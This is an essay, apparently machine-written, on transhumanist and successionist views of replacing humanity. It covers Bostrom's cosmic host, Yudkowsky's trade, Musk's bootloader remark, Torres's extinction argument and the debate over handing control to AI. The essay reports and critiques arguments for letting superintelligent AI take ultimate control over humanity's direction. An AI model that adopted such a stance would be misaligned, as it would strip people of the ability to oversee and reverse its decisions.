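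Successionists lose something too, because they can no longer claim that the universe requires us to make way. In *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), Ted Chu asks what a happy and prosperous humanity is for, and answers that we should create cosmic beings who carry evolution forward. Blackford asks why anyone would be obliged to do this. Chu doesn't believe in a personal God who gives orders, and his goal would exclude humans and be beyond our understanding, let alone our desires. Blackford doubts that it is even coherent to speak of goals that bind us regardless of what we want. A committed realist will disagree, but still has to show that Chu's goal is binding.

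### Value to whom?

Daniel Faggella told the guests at his symposium that they could tie their moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". In her Vox article about the symposium, Sigal Samuel rejects the idea of cosmic value. Like Bernard Williams, she thinks that things can only be valuable to someone, and "we're valuable to us".

Samuel's sentence could mean that nothing is good unless it is good for some conscious being, which is close to what Sidgwick thought. It could also mean that nothing is good except by the standards of someone who values it. The Geometers count as someone on either reading, so the sentence is as true of them as it is of us. If Samuel is right, then, the cosmos provides no basis for preferring either humans or the Geometers.

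The claim is more useful as a reminder that humans have to choose, since the Geometers do not exist and for now only humans can decide whether to create them. If value is always value to someone, the people deciding can use only their own standards, including any concern they have for minds unlike theirs.

### A choice that changes the judge

Choosing a future may change the standards people use to judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned any other way and also changes the standards by which you judge it. Blackford extends this idea from individuals to whole societies. A country might adopt a policy whose results its citizens would have rejected had they known about them in advance. The citizens might later welcome those results because the policy had changed what they valued. Radical enhancement could change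 people's values in this way on a huge scale.

Blackford thinks we probably have to act on the values we have now, but these usually include some openness to change, even in the values themselves. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard between an aspiration, such as a student's wish to become a doctor, and an adventure, such as a young American's trip around Europe to "find herself". Radical enhancement would be a risky adventure, because there are no enhanced people to learn from yet.

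Openness of this kind has limits. Parents may be delighted when their daughter becomes a mathematician, even if she comes to find the family's songs dull, but not if she comes to see the family as we see moths. Blackford's view allows a similar distinction. He thinks nothing requires us to remain human, but he is confident that we all value the social bonds that rest on mutual empathy, and says that enhancement should not undermine them. On that basis, we might accept losing Schubert to become Geometers, but not losing love.

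### Bostrom's cosmic host

Human standards may be too provincial to decide whether the future is good or grand. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues for humility about them. He thinks we probably share the cosmos with a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences, gods or, if we live in a simulation, whoever is running it. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations. These beings may have arrived at shared norms by dealing with one another, or just by predicting what the others would do. Bostrom concludes that we may have reason to build superintelligence that respects such norms, instead of insisting that ours prevail.

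Part of his case is prudential, since powerful neighbours may treat us according to how we behave. He also gives moral reasons. Morality might partly consist of cosmic norms. Even if it doesn't, we may owe the host some cooperation, just as a passenger strong enough to shut the window of a sleeping compartment should still leave it open if everyone else has asked him to. And if moral truth is independent of both us and the host, we have no reason to think that a species with an "idiosyncratic evolutionary trajectory and troubled history" would be better at finding it than minds that surpass us in almost every other kind of knowledge.

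The appeal to superior knowledge is persuasive only if intelligence leads to moral truth, and Street's dilemma applies to the host's values as much as to ours. The sleeping compartment example shows that other people's wishes count, but not how much. Passengers can reasonably ask a stranger to put up with a draught, but not to risk his life by getting off a moving train.

We also can't ask the host what it thinks. Bostrom concedes this, and suggests imagining how things would look to a disinterested observer or to creatures with different evolutionary origins. This is a good practice, but people tend to give imaginary observers their own tastes. A successionist may imagine that the host would approve of the Geometers, and a poet that it would miss the songs. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on assumptions that need better grounding, about what aliens and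 advanced AIs want and how far their thinking converges.

Bostrom does not argue that humans should disappear. He allows that good cosmic citizens may be free to use some of their resources for their own purposes, which could include keeping humans. The Geometers would also have a duty to be humble. They too would be newcomers with a history as peculiar as ours, and would have no better grounds for dismissing love than we have for dismissing their theorems.

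### Is grandeur more in the eye of the beholder?

Judgments of goodness can be checked against the reactions of the creature being judged, while judgments of grandeur mostly cannot. Street argues that pain is bad at least partly because the creature that feels it is inclined to make it stop. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it, and it is then hard to say what is still bad about the sensation. If Street is right, whether a Geometer is suffering depends on its own reactions, and an outsider who thinks its life delightful can be wrong.

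What strikes someone as grand also depends on their own powers. A thousand-year proof would overwhelm any human, but a mind that could finish it in an afternoon might find it no more impressive than long division. This affects some parts of grandeur more than others. Anyone with the right instruments can measure scale and duration, though not how much of either should impress us. Variety depends on which differences an observer notices, so the Geometers' theorems might all look alike to us, as our love songs would to them. Achievement depends less on the observer, because difficulty is relative to the person or being making the attempt. A child's first steps are an achievement even though adults find walking easy. Similarly, a fair-minded Geometer who didn't enjoy Schubert's music could still recognize that he did something remarkable for a human who lived only 31 years.

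The anchor for goodness helps us tell a happy life from a miserable one, but it doesn't help us compare a life of love with a life of mathematics when each delights the person living it. On that question, observers may disagree about goodness as deeply as they do about grandeur. Evidence that the Geometers were miserable would give almost any human judge a strong reason to reject their future, but if the evidence showed they were happy, people would still argue over whether their happiness made up for the loss of love.

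## What transhumanists want for the humans now alive

Transhumanists who hope for real successors to humanity have to decide what should happen to the people now alive. The question did not arise with the Geometers, who inherited the world after humanity had died out peacefully. Many of these transhumanists start from existential risk, which Nick Bostrom defines as a risk that threatens to end "Earth-originating intelligent life" prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development.

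### What the definition leaves open

Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe by what happens to intelligent life and its prospects, without mentioning *Homo sapiens*.

| Outcome | Do humans survive? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| People gradually become posthuman and flourish, and the last unmodified human dies of old age | No | No |
| A machine kills everyone and makes paperclips forever | No | Yes, because it destroys the potential |
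| A machine kills everyone and builds a magnificent civilisation | No | No |
| Contented humans live on Earth for a billion years without ever developing advanced technology | Yes | Yes, because the potential goes unused |

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers only one kind of disaster. It includes a billion years of contented village life but excludes the murder of eight billion people if a magnificent civilisation follows. This may seem perverse, but the murders would still be an atrocity whatever followed them. The danger is that someone might judge futures by existential risk alone and so have no objection to the murders.

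The definition also helps explain why many transhumanists who fear AI don't want to ban it forever. Torres (2026) points out in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that never building superintelligence would count as an existential catastrophe if it meant we never reached what Bostrom calls technological maturity. Scott Alexander has written that a permanent ban would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

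For now, valuing a posthuman future fits well with wanting people to survive, because only humans can bring that future about. A pandemic that killed everyone this year would also prevent every posthuman life. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan's defence of these movements for the magazine Asterisk, argues that the overlap extends to ordinary politics, because people who are well fed, well educated and at peace are better placed to handle dangerous technologies. But this reason for protecting humans treats them as a means. Once successors could manage without us, a transhumanist would need some other reason to want us around.

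### From free choice to replacement

Humanity+ wants people to be free to enhance themselves or to decline. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people should go on having human children, but he can "see the case for letting an existing person choose" eternal youth without brain upgrades. If everyone had this choice, the survival of the species would depend on how many people declined the upgrades and had children.

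Other transhumanists think declining would be unsafe. According to Torres, OpenAI head Sam Altman argues that "we" will survive the arrival of superintelligence only by merging with machines. Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that plans to preserve his brain so that someone can later upload it.

Merging saves the people now alive only if a person can survive it. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that an uploaded mind would not be you, because anyone could copy the program, and if one of two copies then died, you would be both alive and dead. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks both copies would be you, but less so for someone who thinks you survive as long as there is only one copy, or who agrees with Derek Parfit that what matters is whether someone carries on your memories and character. An experiment could hardly settle the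 question, because the upload would sincerely say it was you whether or not it was.

Elon Musk has backed technology to link brains with computers, but he would most like a future in which humans and superintelligent machines coexist. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview broadcast that December, he admires the world of Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which such machines act as friendly guardians and help humans multiply and be happy.

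Supporters of replacing humans do not think humans need to continue to exist. Teslo considers Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, in Arena Magazine, the best account of this impulse. Davis proposes that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose, and writes that "humans exist as an intermediary step". Daniel Faggella, who calls for a worthy successor to humanity, takes a similar view.

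### Yudkowsky's trade

Yudkowsky is known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he told Faggella that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences who cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun. "I would ultimately make that trade-off," he said, though he insisted that this is not "the trade-off we are faced with". Torres quotes the exchange in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*.

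Torres writes that Yudkowsky would "happily" make the trade, but "ultimately" sounds more reluctant than that. The qualification also matters because Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence built with present methods would kill us and leave almost nothing of value in our place. He therefore opposes building one soon, out of concern for both humans and the long future. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind being replaced by a better organism, but was "concerned that the organism won't be better".

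Yudkowsky's answer still shows that he would choose the successors' future over humanity's survival if he could not have both. Someone who accepts the total view would make the same choice, as would many people who think that a universe of kind and joyful minds matters more than the survival of one species. But judging that future better does not give anyone the right to choose it for everyone else, a limit Yudkowsky does not mention in the words Torres quotes.

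Brennan thinks critics take thought experiments about trades that nobody can make too literally. Moral philosophers routinely ask repugnant questions, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a fire, to find out where our principles and intuitions conflict. Studies by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel suggest that ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. Brennan adds that even people who take these arguments seriously usually refuse to follow them all the way, which they call "getting off the crazy train".

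This is a fair defence of asking the question. It is less reassuring about the answer, because Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists, among whom Yudkowsky is influential, are unusual in acting on some of their philosophical conclusions. Yudkowsky's conditions are very strict, since nobody could now know that sacrificing all of humanity would reliably produce good successors. But they protect us only if whoever applies them judges well, and an overconfident engineer might think they were met when they were not.

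### Letting people stay, but not their children

Yudkowsky's remarks about ordinary humans, which Truthdig also quotes, matter more in practice than the trade. He would let living people refuse brain upgrades, but he has "basic moral questions" about having human children once transhuman children are possible. He compares doing so to deliberately having a severely disabled child, in language that Torres finds deeply offensive. Jaron Lanier has met people working in AI who go further and call it unethical to have human babies at all, because parents might become too attached to the biological world.

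A policy can respect every living person and still end the species, which is why the difference between the living and their children matters. Suppose all 8.3 billion people now alive took eternal youth without upgrades and had no human children. Bostrom estimates that people free of lethal disease would live for roughly a thousand years on average. If they did, and their risk of a fatal accident was the same every year, the last of them would die after about 23,000 years. Nobody would have killed them, and most would have lived far longer than anyone does today.

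It would be hard to object to this if they had not wanted children, but easy if the law or their neighbours' contempt had stopped them from having any. Yudkowsky's comparison with disability does not justify such pressure. Many people object to telling disabled people that they should not have been born, and the objection seems no weaker when the supposed disability is being an ordinary human.

Yudkowsky has also wondered whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways" to stay around in their present form. He imagines beings of light having fun in a vast computer powered by the sun, and suggests that people might be sentimental enough to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. Torres reads this as a plan to eliminate humanity. That reading is possible, but Yudkowsky may have meant that everyone would move into the computer and keep the Earth out of affection. Even then,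 the Earth would be left to wildlife, and he does not say what would happen to people who refused to leave.

### Thiel's hesitation

In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the billionaire investor Peter Thiel whether he "would prefer the human race to endure". Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, and began two sentences that he didn't finish. When Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel said the question implied many others. Douthat then asked, "Should the human race survive?" and Thiel answered, "Yes."

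As Torres recounts in *Digital Eugenics*, Thiel said he wants people to be able to change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies. He is not hoping for machines to take over, and he does not want uploading either. He said "I'd rather have my body" than a computer program that simulates him.

The pause caused alarm because most people would answer yes at once. But Thiel had a reason to find the question difficult, since Douthat had just been asking about successor species and the merger of mind and machine. Someone who wants everyone to be free to change almost everything about themselves can promise that "the human race" will endure if the phrase includes our transformed descendants, but not easily if it means *Homo sapiens* as it is now. We can't tell from the pause which meaning Thiel had in mind, or whether he was choosing between them at all. His remarks about the body are better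 evidence, and they support transforming humans rather than replacing them.

### Musk's bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts and loads the much larger operating system. In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

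Many readers thought Musk had changed sides. Torres collects several reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and said that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, also took Musk to be saying that we are building a successor species. Teslo interprets him more mildly, saying that he seems to have come to accept the possibility of succession. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now presented an old warning as a possible success but still stressed the risks of AI.

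The bootloader metaphor is ambiguous about what happens to humans. A bootloader has done its job once the operating system is running, which suggests that humans would no longer be needed. But computers normally keep their bootloaders, because they need them again to restart after a crash.

Musk said something close to this in the December interview. According to 虎嗅网, he still thinks humans may be a bootloader for digital intelligence, which he expects to exceed biological intelligence millions of times over, but he does not conclude that humans should give way to it. He wants us to remain as a last safeguard because nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are, whereas humans are resilient, at least on Earth. He also recalled telling Larry Page that the future must include humans and not only machine consciousness.

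Musk's hour-long interview is better evidence of what he thinks than his fifteen-word post, although he gave the interview after two months of criticism. His statements fit coexistence better than replacement. But his safety argument gives a reason to keep humans only while machines might fail. If digital minds proved robust, he would have to rely on his affection for the Culture and for what he calls the human team.

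### Torres's argument that humans would not last

Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans should exist alongside us, from a "replacement view", on which they should take our place. Torres thinks that the difference will not matter much in practice, because creating posthumans would lead to our extinction whatever their creators wanted. The argument runs roughly as follows:

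1. Transhumanists succeed in creating posthumans, or in becoming posthuman, and posthumans run the world.
2. Ordinary humans then become obsolete in science, technology, the economy and politics.
3. Humans go on using land, energy and materials that posthumans could put to uses they think better.
4. Posthumans will not keep beings who are useless to them and in their way.
5. So *Homo sapiens* dies out soon after the posthuman era begins.

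In the Truthdig essay, Torres extends this to people who work on AI safety. Torres argues that a superintelligence we can't control would kill us, and one we can control would give its makers their posthuman utopia and we would die out anyway, so the outcome is the same. Humanity does go extinct in both cases, but the outcomes are very different for the people involved. An uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, while under a controlled one people may live long lives and die of natural causes.

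Torres has a good case that many transhumanists expect the first three steps. The conclusion depends on the fourth, which is a prediction that posthumans, with their overwhelming power, will not tolerate a weaker group that has nothing to offer them. "Useless" here means useless to posthumans, since humans would still be farmers, doctors and friends to one another.

Human history gives mixed evidence for Torres's prediction. People have driven many species to extinction and have often taken land from weaker peoples. But they also spend years caring for parents with dementia, who can give them nothing in return. How posthumans treated us might depend on whether they saw us as relatives or as wildlife. Torres stresses that most transhumanists want posthumans to be transformed versions of present people, and such posthumans would have unenhanced parents, friends and perhaps children. Minds built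 from scratch would have no such ties, which is one reason James Hughes fears them more than he fears enhanced humans. Torres's prediction is therefore more plausible for artificial successors than for the posthumans most transhumanists want to become.

### Could those who stay keep the Earth?

The simplest form of coexistence would leave the Earth to people who want to remain human, while posthumans take everything else. Anders Sandberg has imagined a moral trade of this kind. Posthumans would give up very little by their own standards, since the Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the sun's light and they could collect all the rest.

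Posthumans would find it easier to tolerate us if doing so required little sacrifice, but they would still need to care about us at least slightly. Those who accepted the total view would still count every year that humans occupied the Earth as a loss, because its sunlight could support a great many digital minds. Posthumans who respected rights or valued variety would be the most likely to leave us alone.

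The arrangement would also have to last. If there were a 1 per cent chance each century that the most powerful posthumans would stop tolerating humans, the chance that humans would still have the Earth would be about 37 per cent after 10,000 years and less than one in 20,000 after 100,000 years. Torres's conclusion is therefore much more plausible over very long periods than over the "brief moment" that Torres predicts. Humans' chances could be better if the risk fell as the arrangement became traditional, or if posthumans had reasons to enforce it against one another. For example, a posthuman minority might defend humans' rights because it feared losing its own rights next.

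Humans might also leave the Earth by choice. Their children would grow up knowing that they could join the posthumans and live for a thousand years, and many would probably go. The human population could still survive. The Amish refuse much of modern technology and some of their children leave, but they have large families and their numbers have doubled roughly every twenty years. However, laws protect the Amish and their neighbours find them useful to trade with, and humans could not count on being useful to posthumans.

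For these reasons, a promise that humans can stay is worth little without some account of who would enforce it. The other transhumanist proposals for coexistence include little detail about enforcement. Humanity+ wants unmodified people to be able to live in secluded communities, and Musk's favourite example comes from a series of novels in which Banks chose to make the machines kind.

### Old forms of life that survived

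Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, defends transhumanism against a similar charge in *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He is replying to Adam Kirsch and the science journalist Adam Becker, not to Torres, but his main argument also applies to Torres's prediction. Ćirković thinks biology contradicts the critics' assumption that whatever came before must disappear when something more advanced evolves. Microbes that use oxygen did not wipe out those that can't. Bacteria found new places to live after complex cells evolved, and birds and lizards flourished alongside mammals.

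These examples refute the claim that successors always replace their predecessors. But many of the older forms survived because they lived differently from the newcomers. Microbes that can't tolerate oxygen, for example, still live in mud and in animals' guts. Humans and posthumans, by contrast, might want the same land and energy, at least at first. The closest precedent for different kinds of humans living side by side is also discouraging, since Neanderthals and several other human species once shared the planet with ours and only ours is left. Researchers disagree about how far our ancestors were to blame for the extinctions, and Neanderthals survive in a small way in the DNA of many living people.

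Ćirković also argues that refusing to become posthuman would not keep humanity as it is. Biological and cultural evolution would continue, and an unenhanced society would still have to deal with climate change and with fanatics with weapons of mass destruction. This is a useful correction to Torres, because we have to compare the risk that posthumans would displace us with the risks of a future without them. But a society that refused to create posthumans could still work on some of those risks, such as pandemics and asteroids.

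Ćirković says that most living transhumanists do not regard the extinction of ordinary humanity as "necessary, unavoidable or desirable". This may well be true, though he cites no survey. He also says that "disappear" should mean vanishing without trace, not changing into something better that keeps human values and knowledge. Torres could reply that this only changes the definition. A transhumanist can sincerely oppose humanity's disappearance in Ćirković's sense and still look forward to a world with no *Homo sapiens*, which is terminal extinction without final extinction.

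### What the label leaves out

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and six related movements, including rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres treats the bundle as closely tied to the wish for human extinction. Brennan accepts that people in these movements share assumptions that outsiders might miss, just as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But people can share assumptions and still reach different conclusions. An effective altruist may believe that AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman or to see posthumans take over.

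Brennan also notes that people in these movements raise money, take part in government and advise people on how to talk to journalists, as all social movements do. The large funders among them pay for help to people now alive as well as for work on the distant future. Brennan thinks Torres's real disagreement with the movements is about what a good future would look like. Torres has called for slowing or even halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies and to disabled people who depend on machines.

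This is a good answer to anyone who holds a malaria charity responsible for Faggella's views. It does less to answer the charge about extinction, because people who behave well today can still have a plan that would end badly for humans later. Torres's argument would apply even to well-meaning transhumanists if posthumans behaved as Torres predicts. The drawbacks of Torres's alternative don't affect whether that prediction is right, though they do affect what we should do if it is uncertain.

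### Losing control without dying out

In late 2026 the AI industry was arguing about a different question, whether humans should hand over control to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that an all-powerful AI should have ultimate control over the direction of our species. People could lose control and survive, as in the Culture novels, or keep control and die out, for example by voting to make way for machines.

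The dispute was already public on 25 November, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people at the AI company Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as designing a drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Williams does not believe Amodei's denial, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that it matches Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz complains, however, that the companies that reject handover have no better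 plan, and says the only alternative he knows of that is at least as good is not building superintelligence.

A person might oppose replacement but accept handover, or want humans to keep control but not mind what happens to the species in a million years. But control affects how safe coexistence would be, because people who have given it up can't refuse if their rulers later decide that the Earth has a better use. Alexander, as Teslo quotes him, would let a godlike and fully aligned AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Humans would have little to fear if he is right about its values, but they could not reverse the decision if he is wrong.

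### How many people accept replacement?

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the public, or of AI researchers, whether they would accept posthumans or machines replacing humans. Torres asserts that practically everyone on Earth opposes letting digital minds take over. That is probably close to the truth, given how many Americans told Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues that they wanted to ban sentient AI, but wanting a ban is not the same as having a view about whether humans should be replaced.

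Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. This is an informal guess about a small group, and it concerns who should be in control. Teslo thinks successionism proper is uncommon, while Lanier says he often meets people in AI who believe it would be good to wipe humans out. Both are reporting conversations, and startling opinions are easier to remember than ordinary ones.

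A useful survey would need separate questions about living people, their children and the species. Someone might refuse to die for any successor, be content for their grandchildren to have redesigned brains, and not care whether *Homo sapiens* exists in a million years. If asked only whether humanity should survive, that person might hesitate as long as Thiel did.
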